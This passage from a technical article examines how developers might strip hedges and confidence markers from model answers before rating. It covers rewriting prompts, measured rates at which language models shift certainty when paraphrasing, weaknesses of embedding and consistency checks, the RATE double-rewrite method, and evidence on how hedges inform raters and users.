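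**Giving every claim one mild hedge**, such as "I think", avoids making doubtful answers sound certain. This can work when a judge compares two answers, since the judge models in EMBER were about as accurate when both answers had hedges as when neither did. A shared style may also help even if it isn't neutral. In *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting both answers in a humorous style lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's self-preference score from 8.4% to 5.9%.

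But this target requires editing nearly every sentence, including ones no one would doubt. An answer with thirty claims would contain "I think" thirty times. The added hedges would also lower scores when a judge model that penalizes hedges rates answers individually, which matters if the developer compares those scores with a fixed pass mark.

**A standard confidence label** replaces each marker with a level, such as low, medium or high. Two equally confident answers then get the same label, whether they used "I'd imagine" or "my best guess is". Unlike the other two targets, the label still shows the rater how confident the answer sounded, so a rater who dislikes doubt can penalize "low" just as easily as "I'm not sure".

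To assign the levels, a developer needs to know how confident each phrase sounds. Yeh, Dong and colleagues took four steps to build a lexicon with this information in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026).

1. Language models supplied the phrases, from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt".
2. Another model worked each phrase into 20 sentences that a reader can't check, such as "The neighbour is home".
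3. Three small language models scored every sentence three times, from 0 to 100, for how confident it sounded. This gave up to 180 scores per phrase.
4. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and fitted a Beta distribution to them, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β.

The mean of the distribution, α/(α + β), shows how confident the phrase sounds on average, and the sum α + β shows how closely the scores agree. For example, Beta(14, 6) and Beta(1.4, 0.6) both have a mean of 0.7, but their standard deviations are 0.10 and about 0.26. A phrase with the second distribution is a poor choice for a standard wording, because one reader may take it as near certainty and another as a 50% chance. "I'm fairly confident" may be such a phrase, since Zhou and colleagues found that people varied greatly in how they treated expressions of that type.

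Yeh and colleagues use the lexicon to make answers better calibrated, so that their wording matches how often they are right. Their system estimates the mean confidence μ of an answer and adjusts it:

μ′ = σ(w · ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + b)

The system learns w and b from answers already marked right or wrong. If w = 1 and b = −1, for example, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.77. The system then finds the 30 phrases with the closest means, picks the five whose whole distributions match best, and has a language model rewrite the answer using those five as a guide. When the researchers gave the rewriter only the values of α and β, the new text's confidence matched the target less closely, which suggests that a rewriter needs example wording as well as numbers.

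A developer preparing answers for rating should use the lexicon but skip the adjustment. If a model is right 60% of the time when it writes "definitely", the adjusted answer would sound about 60% sure, and the rater would reward the model for calibration that the rewriter added.

The lexicon has weaknesses too, because its scores come from language models. Their spread reflects variation across three models and 20 sentences, not across human readers. The models' scores correlated strongly with human ratings (0.85), but the models' prompt included human-rated phrases as examples, taken from the same project as the test ratings. The prompt also told the models to score sentences without hedges "towards 100", so the scores for those sentences are not independent evidence that plain statements sound confident.

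Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected the human ratings for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They also trained a small model to score a whole sentence at once, which could suit answers in which several markers interact. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 for a prompted GPT-5. But the researchers kept only about a quarter of their 50,000 ratings, discarding those far from the average for each level of confidence. This removed careless ratings but probably some honest disagreement too, so the model's error against an ordinary reader's ratings is likely to be larger.

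Labels also need a rule for claims without a marker. Labelling them "high" fits the way people read them, and it stops a model from gaining an advantage by leaving its confidence unstated. If "I'm fairly confident" counts as medium and "definitely" as high, the three targets give these versions of the bridge answer:

| Target | Bridge answer |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The bridge opened in about 1932, and it is the longest of its type, though this may depend on how length is measured. |
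| One mild hedge | I think the bridge opened in about 1932, and I think it is the longest of its type, though this may depend on how length is measured. |
| Confidence label | The bridge opened in about 1932 [medium], and it is the longest of its type [high], though this may depend on how length is measured. |

Bare assertion is the most practical of the three for comparing two answers on content alone, because it leaves most of the text untouched and a developer can check every edit. Labels are better if the rating should reward a model for knowing when it is unsure, and a developer can show them to the rater separately from the text.

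### A rewriting instruction

The instruction below has the rewriter turn claims into bare assertions and return a list of edits instead of a new text. The rewriter needs the question because "I think" should stay if the user asked for an opinion. But with the question, it may also correct factual errors, for example by changing the bridge's opening date to 1931, and the rater would then score the correction instead of the original answer. The fourth rule forbids such corrections.

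> List the edits needed to remove signs of the writer's confidence or doubt from this answer. Do not rewrite the answer.
>
> 1. Delete first-person phrases that only show confidence or doubt ("I think", "I'm certain that") and words that only add emphasis ("definitely"). Delete "probably" and percentages if they describe a fact that is already settled. Keep all of these if the question asks for an opinion or a probability.
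> 2. Change "might", "could conceivably" and similar expressions of possibility to "may". Change "I don't think it did" to "It did not".
> 3. Keep approximations, conditions, sources, specific caveats, permissions, obligations, negated boosters such as "not definitely", and statements that the answer is unknown. Keep every number not covered by rule 1.
> 4. Do not correct mistakes, improve the style or add information.
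> 5. For each edit, quote enough of the original text, word for word, to identify the place, then give the replacement and the rule you applied. Include any change the grammar requires, even in another sentence.
> 6. If you can't tell whether a hedge is part of the claim, keep it. If nothing needs editing, return an empty list.

For the bridge answer, the model should return two edits under the first rule, changing "I'm fairly confident the bridge" to "The bridge" and "it is definitely the longest" to "it is the longest". A simple program can make both replacements and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. It can also reject any edit that changes a date, name or negation without citing a rule that allows it, and send that answer to a person.

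## How often does rewriting change the meaning, and how can this be checked?

When a language model paraphrases a sentence about a scientific finding, about half the time it changes how certain the sentence sounds. Most of these changes are probably slight, but more raise certainty than lower it, and common checks on meaning don't detect them. Neutralizing is harder to check than paraphrasing because the rewriter must change certainty in some places and leave it unchanged everywhere else.

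### How often paraphrasing changes certainty

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what they call certainty distortion. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then a rewrite changes it by

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. The researchers also report increases and decreases separately.

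No instrument measures c(x) directly, so the researchers had a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, estimate how it differed between the original and the rewrite. The judge was given the two as "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which was the original, and chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. It then judged the pair in the opposite order. If both answers favoured the same text but by different amounts, the researchers kept the weaker one. If the answers conflicted, they counted the pair as unchanged. On the scientific sentences, between 7% and 18% of pairs produced a conflict, depending on the model and the task.

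To validate GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 20 pairs each. These people agreed only a little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The judge's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.47, while a typical person's correlated with the average of the other people at 0.34. GPT-5.4-mini is therefore a fair substitute for one human reader, but a single reader's verdict on a single pair is unreliable, so the results are more useful for comparing models and instructions than for judging individual pairs.

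Five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. The table shows how often each model changed the certainty of a sentence, and the ratio of increases to decreases.

| Model | Scientific paraphrase | Scientific news style | Medical paraphrase | Medical plain language | Increases per decrease: science / medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 / 3.0 |
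| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 / 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 / 0.6 |

In a typical increase in certainty, Gemini paraphrased a claim about happiness when a couple has its first child, changing "may be strongest" to "is strongest". In the X-ray reports, a heart outline that "appears top normal in size" became a heart that "is a normal size".

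A cautious sentence has more room to become more certain than to become more cautious, which could explain part of the shift toward certainty. To check this, Belem and colleagues compared the 100 least certain scientific sentences with the 100 most certain. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also made about a fifth of the most certain sentences sound more certain.

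Shortening explains some of the increases in certainty, since dropping "may" or "the evidence suggests" saves words. But several models still raised the certainty about half the time in news-style rewrites that differed from the original by at most one word.

Larger models did not reliably do better. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4-nano, at 46.1%. On medical paraphrases, Opus 4.7 was barely better than Haiku (27.4% against 29.1%). Developers have since released stronger models, which may have lower rates.

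Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When each model paraphrased its own output five times, most of the change in scientific sentences came with the first paraphrase, but in the X-ray reports, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one chain, the wording about pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) went from "could" to "may be present" and finally to "are present". A system that needs several rewrites of an answer should therefore make each one from the stored original.

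Asking a model to preserve certainty only partly prevents distortion. The researchers added three instructions to the prompt: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Averaged over the five models, distortion in scientific paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases in certainty fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while decreases fell only from about 24% to 21%, so the two became roughly equal. These opposite errors may largely cancel in an average over thousands of texts, but a rater scores each answer separately, so making one answer too cautious does not correct for making another too confident.

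### How serious are the changes?

The headline rates count every change, however small. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs that the judge rated clearly different, the rate for news-style rewrites fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still made more increases than decreases.

The judge also reports some changes that probably aren't there. The researchers tested an earlier version of its prompt on sentences that other models had edited to sound surer, less sure or equally sure. With that prompt, the judge detected 91 of 100 increases and 99 of 100 decreases, but also reported a change in 13 of the 100 pairs meant to be equal. Some of those 13 changes may be real, since three of the researchers agreed poorly on pairs of this kind.

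The scientific paraphrasing prompt probably raised the rate too. It included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the original, so models had to replace "suggests" even where it was the best word. The medical paraphrasing prompt had no such instruction, which may partly explain the lower rates in that column. The researchers suggest a different reason. Models are trained on many general scientific claims and may fall back on familiar wordings, whereas their training gives them no information about a particular patient's X-ray.

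The rates were lower for whole documents. When the five models paraphrased or summarized 500 research abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that appeared in both versions, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as preliminary because they did not validate the document-level judge against human ratings. Even so, a rate of 15% per claim would be high for a neutralizer. If changes occurred independently, an answer with ten claims would have none altered only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰).

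### Intended and unintended changes

Belem and colleagues did not test neutralizing, and their measure, certainty distortion, can't be applied to it unchanged. In the bridge answer, deleting "I'm fairly confident" makes the date sound more certain, as intended, but changing "this may depend" to "this depends" wrongly makes the caveat sound more certain too. Certainty distortion counts both changes the same way, so a perfect neutralizer working on heavily hedged answers would score very badly. The measure becomes useful here only if the comparison excludes the spans the rewriter was allowed to edit.

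The prompt has the same conflict, because an instruction to preserve certainty contradicts an instruction to delete "I think". The developer therefore has to specify which expressions each instruction covers. A model that rewords the whole answer then has to apply two opposite rules in neighbouring clauses, and the results above suggest that it would often get the second one wrong. This is another reason to edit only marked spans.

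When models reword text, they most often add certainty to cautious sentences, so a neutralizer that rewords whole answers would probably overstate a careful model's claims more than a blunt model's. The careful model would then lose points for overstatements that the rewriter introduced.

### Why common checks miss the problem

Developers often check a rewrite by comparing embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the model represents the two texts in nearly the same way. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used this check on their confident and cautious versions of research papers. They split each paper into passages, matched each passage with the most similar one in the other version, and averaged the results. The cautious versions scored 0.998, even though they contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and the originals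 only 1.5. A score this high therefore doesn't show that a rewrite has preserved the original's level of certainty.

The average is so high partly because most of the text did not change. In the cautious versions, 72% of the sentences the researchers could match were identical to the originals. Embeddings are also insensitive to hedges and negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, a 2026 paper on checking claims against a collection of texts, compares two long sentences that differ only in "may be" and "may very well be". Their similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

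Embedding similarity is no more reliable for short sentences. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compares "Global warming is real" with three other sentences, using a popular embedding model called MPNet. The sentence calling global warming a hoax scored 0.81, higher than the one saying there is "no doubt" it is real (0.78). A sentence saying there is not enough evidence to claim it is real scored 0.72.

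Truong and colleagues then trained a version of MPNet that handles negation much better, lowering the score for the "hoax" sentence to 0.39. It would still be a poor way to check whether a neutralizer has removed a hedge, because its training data treats "I will probably go to school" as a good match for "I will go to school". Training on such pairs pulls the scores of hedged and plain sentences closer together.

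Factual-consistency scores come closer to what a developer needs. AlignScore, for example, uses a trained model to estimate how well one text supports another. Macharla Vasu and colleagues averaged its scores from original to rewrite and from rewrite to original. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. Deleting hedges and boosters from both texts before comparing them raised the score for the cautious versions to 0.935.

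AlignScore responds to hedges, but a developer can't tell from a score of 0.895 whether the rewriter changed only what it should have. Deleting the markers before comparing the texts is a better test, because any remaining difference must come from something else. The share of identical sentences in the cautious versions rose only from 71.9% to 73.9% after deletion, so nearly all the sentences that the rewriter changed also differed in other words. Some of those words, such as "attempt to" and "seeking to", express caution but aren't on the researchers' list of hedges, and others are ordinary rephrasing.

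Other consistency checkers have similar weaknesses. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that all six metrics it tested gave different scores after edits that kept the meaning, although MiniCheck's scores changed very little. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found the same sensitivity to harmless edits, and also found that one metric, QuestEval, did not score summaries meaningfully higher after their errors were corrected.

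Two checkers with similar accuracy can also flag different claims. In *Verify with Caution* (2025), GPT-4-turbo and a smaller model, Bespoke-7B, had balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. On 5 of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged as unsupported. A developer who switched between them would get a similar error rate but reject a different set of rewrites.

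Belem and colleagues found that models trained to rate certainty, including Pei and Jurgens', missed most increases in certainty. These models score one sentence at a time, and many plain sentences already score near the maximum. One model gave 0.997 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested" the importance of a liver disease process, and 0.999 after an editor changed the verb to "strongly support". The models detected decreases fairly well, so they would catch a rewriter that adds hedges but miss many cases in which it overstates a claim.

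Checking only the conclusion is weaker still. For *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite Reddit comments on personal conflicts to engage more openly with the other person's view. The rewrites kept the original verdict on who was in the wrong in 97.9% of cases. Hedging is one of the features that make a comment sound receptive, so rewrites that hedge more should pass this check. But that means a neutralizer's developer can't use it to detect whether a comment's other claims became stronger or weaker.

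### Separating the markers from the rewriter's other changes

Rewriters also polish the prose, so a developer whose neutralized answers get higher ratings can't tell how much of the gain came from removing hedges. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites in their own experiment may have been more fluent than the originals.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) rewrites each answer twice to correct for unintended changes introduced by the rewriter. The usual method compares an original answer with its rewrite, so only one of the two texts contains these changes. RATE instead compares the rewrite with a second rewrite made from it, in which the model has put the removed feature back. Both texts have then been through the rewriter, so the effects of its unintended changes should cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

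To apply this to hedges, let R be the score from a reward model, Re(y, 0) a version of answer y without hedges, and Re(y, 1) a version with them. The estimate for a hedged answer is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a plain answer it is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

In both cases, δ is the score with hedges minus the score without them. The average of δ over all answers is the estimated effect of hedging.

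An example in *RATE* shows why the second rewrite matters. The researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores, which it presumably doesn't. One review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so its estimate is zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

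The next table uses invented scores for two answers. The rewriter's polishing adds 0.4 points to whatever it touches.

| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Original against first rewrite | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer | 2.0 | 3.1 (plain) | 2.4 (hedged) | 2.0 − 3.1 = −1.1 | 2.4 − 3.1 = −0.7 |
| Plain answer | 3.0 | 2.6 (hedged) | 3.4 (plain) | 2.6 − 3.0 = −0.4 | 2.6 − 3.4 = −0.8 |

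With a single rewrite, polishing makes the hedge penalty look 0.4 points too large for the hedged answer and 0.4 points too small for the plain one. These errors cancel here because there is one answer of each kind. They would not cancel for a developer who tests a neutralizer only on hedged answers, and who would then attribute to hedge removal an improvement that came partly from better prose.

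RATE assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the answer has hedges. Typo correction meets the first assumption, because GPT-4o corrects typos whatever else it is doing. But removing hedges tends to shorten an answer and adding them lengthens it, so a reward model that favours length would bias the estimate. The second rewrite may also put "perhaps" where the original had "I'm fairly confident", or fail to restore a "may" that the first rewrite wrongly deleted. δ then measures the effect of the rewriter's hedges, not of those in the original answer.

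RATE is cheap enough for routine use. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost Reber and colleagues about $60. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, also rewrote each text twice with GPT-4o. But RATE estimates an average over many answers, so a developer can use it to measure how much hedges affect a reward model's scores but not to check whether a particular rewrite is safe to show to a rater.

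A simpler control is to compare neutralizing with an ordinary paraphrase. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence of the question changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure is weak evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues recommend a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words as the edit under test. If neutralizing reverses 15% of a judge model's verdicts and a matched paraphrase reverses 14%, most of the reversals probably weren't caused by the change in hedges. The paraphrase has to keep the original hedges and boosters, and the results of Belem and colleagues suggest that a developer should check that it does before relying on it.

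### An acceptance test

An acceptance test compares each rewrite with a reference version of the answer to determine whether the rater sees the rewrite or the original. A program makes the reference version by deleting from the original only the markers that are nearly always safe to remove, such as "I think" and "definitely". It leaves these markers in place when they are negated. For the bridge answer, this produces the bare-assertion version shown earlier, which keeps "about" and "may".

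Comparing the rewrite with this text instead of the original keeps the permitted edits from counting as errors. The test then has five steps.

1. Match each claim in the reference version with its counterpart in the rewrite.
2. Test whether each claim implies its counterpart, in both directions.
3. Compare how certain the matched claims sound.
4. If any step fails, keep the original wording.
5. Have people check a sample of the results.

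**Matching claims** is easy when the rewriter edits only marked spans, because the sentences stay in order and identical ones need no further check. After a full rewrite, a language model has to list the claims and match them across the two texts. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a judge model to split answers into single assertions and rate how decisive each one is. Belem and colleagues had their judge model return "N/A" when a claim had no counterpart, which separates missing or invented content from changes in certainty. A claim that appears in only one of the two texts should fail the test.

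**Testing implication both ways** catches different errors in each direction, as these rewrites of the bridge answer show.

| Change in the rewrite | Does the reference imply the rewrite? | Does the rewrite imply the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| "about 1932" becomes "1932" | No | Yes |
| "may depend" becomes "depends" | No | Yes |
| The opening date is missing | Yes | No |
| "1932" becomes "1937" | No | No |
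| "opened in" becomes "dates from" | Yes | Yes |

If a test checked only whether the rewrite implies the reference, it would accept the first two changes, which are the overstatements a neutralizer is most likely to produce. If it checked only the reverse, it would accept the missing date. The pair will usually fail if the rewriter correctly removed a marker that is not on the program's list, such as "probably" before a settled fact. A developer can send these cases to a model prompted with the full rules for deleting, replacing and keeping words.

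**Comparing certainty** should follow the method of Belem and colleagues, with both texts in one prompt, no labels showing which is the rewrite, and a second run in the opposite order. This step catches changes that an implication test may miss, such as "the results suggest" becoming "the results show". The developer must decide how large a difference counts as a failure. If the judge wrongly reports a change in 13% of equal pairs, as in the early test of its prompt, an answer with five reworded sentences would fail about half the time even if their certainty hadn't changed. Rejecting only clear differences that appear in both orders would avoid most of these false alarms. Slight differences can go into the sample that people check.

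**Keeping the original wording** can mean undoing one edit or the whole rewrite. If the program edits only marked spans, it restores just the phrase whose edit failed, so one bad edit to "about" doesn't bring back "I'm fairly confident". After a full rewrite, it has to restore the whole answer. If the rater is comparing two answers, the program should then restore the other one too, so that hedges don't count against only one of them.

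*DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, handles failed rewrites similarly. It measures how much a model's preference depends on tone and formatting by neutralizing them in the preferred answer, and it sets the measure to zero when no valid rewrite exists. A zero can mean either that tone and formatting made no difference or that their effect couldn't be tested. Developers of neutralizers should record every failure to avoid this ambiguity. Heavily hedged answers will probably fail most often because they need the most edits, and if many of them reach the rater unchanged, the penalty on hedges will remain where it is largest.

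People need to check rewrites by hand because the automatic steps can all miss the same error. If the program's list wrongly includes a phrase, the program removes it from both the reference version and the rewrite, so no later automatic step can detect the loss. The people who check should therefore see the untouched original. They should also answer a narrow question, such as whether any fact could make one text true and the other false, because the 129 people in the certainty study agreed very little when asked which text sounded surer.

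If a random sample of 100 accepted rewrites contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. With 300 rewrites and no errors, that limit falls to 1%. A random sample may contain few heavily hedged answers, so the developer should sample those separately. A smaller sample of rejected rewrites would show whether the test is too strict.

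## When does a rater need to see the hedges?

A rater needs to see the hedges to judge whether the model's stated confidence was justified or whether a user could safely act on the answer. The rater can check whether a claim is true without them.

Suppose a lorry driver asks how much weight a bridge can carry, and the model replies, "I'm not sure, but I think the limit is 10 tonnes." The real limit is 7.5 tonnes. The claim is false with or without the hedge, so the model's low confidence was justified. A driver who reads the hedge will probably look for a sign before crossing, which makes the answer less dangerous than it would be without the hedge.

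Neutralizing turns the reply into "The limit is 10 tonnes." A rater who sees only this version can still mark the claim wrong. But the rater would also conclude that the model was overconfident and that its answer encouraged the driver to cross, and neither is true of the original reply.

Developers often ask for a single overall score without saying how much truth, confidence and safety should count, so each rater has to decide. Whether neutralizing hedges and boosters helps or harms that score depends on how much weight each of the three should get.

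### Four kinds of answer become two

In symbols, the ideal ranking that Fein and colleagues propose is

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

where r is the reward, C a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U an expression of uncertainty. A hedge should cost a correct answer something, because it makes the answer less useful. It should help an incorrect one, because it warns the reader.

To test this, they compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, the reverse of the last step of the ranking. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

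A neutralizer would delete that opening, so C+U becomes C and I+U becomes I. The rater can then distinguish answers only by whether they are correct. This improves on the five reward models, because a wrong answer no longer scores higher for sounding sure. The new scores also satisfy the ranking, since its ≥ signs allow ties, but a tie gives a model no reason to hedge the answers it is likely to get wrong.

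Suppose a model has settled on an answer and hedges it with probability h. If the neutral version earns reward R, the expected reward is

h · R + (1 − h) · R = R

The value of h doesn't affect the reward, whether the answer is right or wrong. Reinforcement learning on this reward therefore can't teach the model when to hedge. The model would probably keep its hedging habits from earlier training, or change them for unrelated reasons, such as a separate reward for short answers.

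The rules for deleting, replacing and keeping words delete "I think" but leave "may" in place. If the rater marks down "It may have opened in 1932", the model scores higher by writing "I think it opened in 1932", which the rater sees as "It opened in 1932". Training would then favour the hedges that the rewriter deletes over those it keeps, regardless of the model's confidence.

### Two models with the same accuracy

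The Brier score shows how much information can be lost when hedges are removed. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the probability the reader gives a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Imagine two models that each get 7 of 10 questions right. One hedges exactly its three errors, and the other never hedges. A reader gives plain claims a probability of 0.9 and hedged claims 0.3. The mean Brier scores are

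(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.034 for the model that hedges its errors, and

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25 for the model that never hedges.

If two models each answer seven of ten questions correctly, but only one hedges on its three wrong answers, only that model's users know which answers to check. Once the hedges are neutralized, a rater sees seven right answers and three wrong ones from each model and rates the two alike.

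Neutralizing can also hide bad hedging. The table adds two more models with the same accuracy.

| Which answers the model hedges | Mean Brier score | Correct answers after neutralizing |
|---|---|---|
| Its three errors | 0.034 | 7 of 10 |
| None | 0.25 | 7 of 10 |
| Three chosen at random | 0.286 on average | 7 of 10 |
| Three of its correct answers | 0.394 | 7 of 10 |

Random hedging is worse than none here, because most of the hedged answers are right and the reader doubts them for no reason. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, a hedge improves the expected score only if the answer has less than a 60% chance of being right, the midpoint of the two.

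Real readers don't agree on such numbers, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. In the reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those that began "I'm pretty confident it's" 84%.

### How much do hedges tell a rater?

The case for showing hedges to raters is weak if models hedge almost at random. Zhou and colleagues found that 2023 models were right in 53% of answers with boosters and 32% of answers with hedges, which gives a rough idea of how informative the markers were. If the two kinds of answer were equally common, a reader who ignored the markers and gave every answer the average chance of being right would have a Brier score of 0.244. A reader who knew both rates and used the markers would have a score of 0.233, which is less than 5% better. Qualifications in research writing may be no better,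 since the students in Liao and colleagues' study agreed that only 16 of 60 added qualifications were warranted.

Gabrielle Kaili-May Liu and Arman Cohan tested 13 newer models on 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026). They asked only whether each model used its own hedges consistently, without assuming that it would use "perhaps" as a person does.

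To measure how confident a model was in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. If 8 of 10 did not, the confidence was 0.8. For each hedge, they then averaged the confidence over all the sentences in which the model used it, and they treated the absence of a hedge as one more marker.

Different markers had similar average confidence. Within one set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was typically 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, even though confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1. A hedge's meaning also changed between subjects. For GPT-5, a marker's average confidence on one set of questions differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from another set.

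Most models ranked their markers in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between sets was 0.88 with plain sentences included and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A rater can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but much less from which hedge it used.

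Liu and Cohan measured consistency, not accuracy, and a model can repeat the same error every time. They did find that markers tended to have higher average confidence on question sets that the model answered well, with correlations above 0.6 for seven of the 13 models but only 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newest in the study. This mostly shows that models are less sure on hard subjects, and it doesn't show that they can tell which answers they got wrong.

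Asking a model for a numerical confidence instead of a hedge may not help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites 2023 work in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. A confidence label based on such reports would nearly always be "high".

All this is a good reason to give current hedges little weight in a rating, but a weaker reason to hide them during training. Models may hedge badly partly because ratings never rewarded them for hedging well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* also notes that the fine-tuning method from *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* improved the match between hedges and confidence. If a developer removes hedges before every rating because they carry little information, the ratings can't help make them more informative.

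### What hedges do to readers

Hedges can help readers avoid errors even when they carry no information about which answers are wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some participants, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". The researchers chose those answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

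People who saw these hedges agreed with the engine 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw answers without hedges, and their own answers were more accurate (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, at 74.2%.

The benefit came from general caution. Participants searched the internet themselves more often when an answer had a first-person hedge (34.1% versus 23.0%). In an exploratory analysis of that group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the engine was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the engine was right. If those effects stayed the same, random hedges would stop helping once the engine was right about 74% of the time. Many current models do better than that on ordinary questions, so their hedges are useful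 only if they are informative.

Participants who saw first-person hedges gave more accurate answers but were also less willing to use the engine again, at 2.91 on a five-point scale against 3.25 for those who saw none. Training on users' preferences would probably have removed the hedges that helped them. This is a reason to measure what people do with an answer as well as how much they like it.

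Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested hedges that did carry information. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one; guessing would give 50%.

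The internal confidence of the models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, scored 75% to 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The internal confidence contained information about the models' errors that their wording did not convey.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers kept only the judgments in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In practice, a user who sees an accurate hedge also needs a way to look up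 the answer.

More detailed information about confidence doesn't always make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or colours that marked how uncertain the model was about each word.

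People agreed with the model more when they saw the coloured words, and they checked outside sources less when they saw scores for each step. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays also differed in how they looked and how the researchers estimated the scores, so the level of detail may not explain all of the differences in the results. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a label on every claim will make people more careful than one label on the whole answer.

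### How benchmarks score hedging

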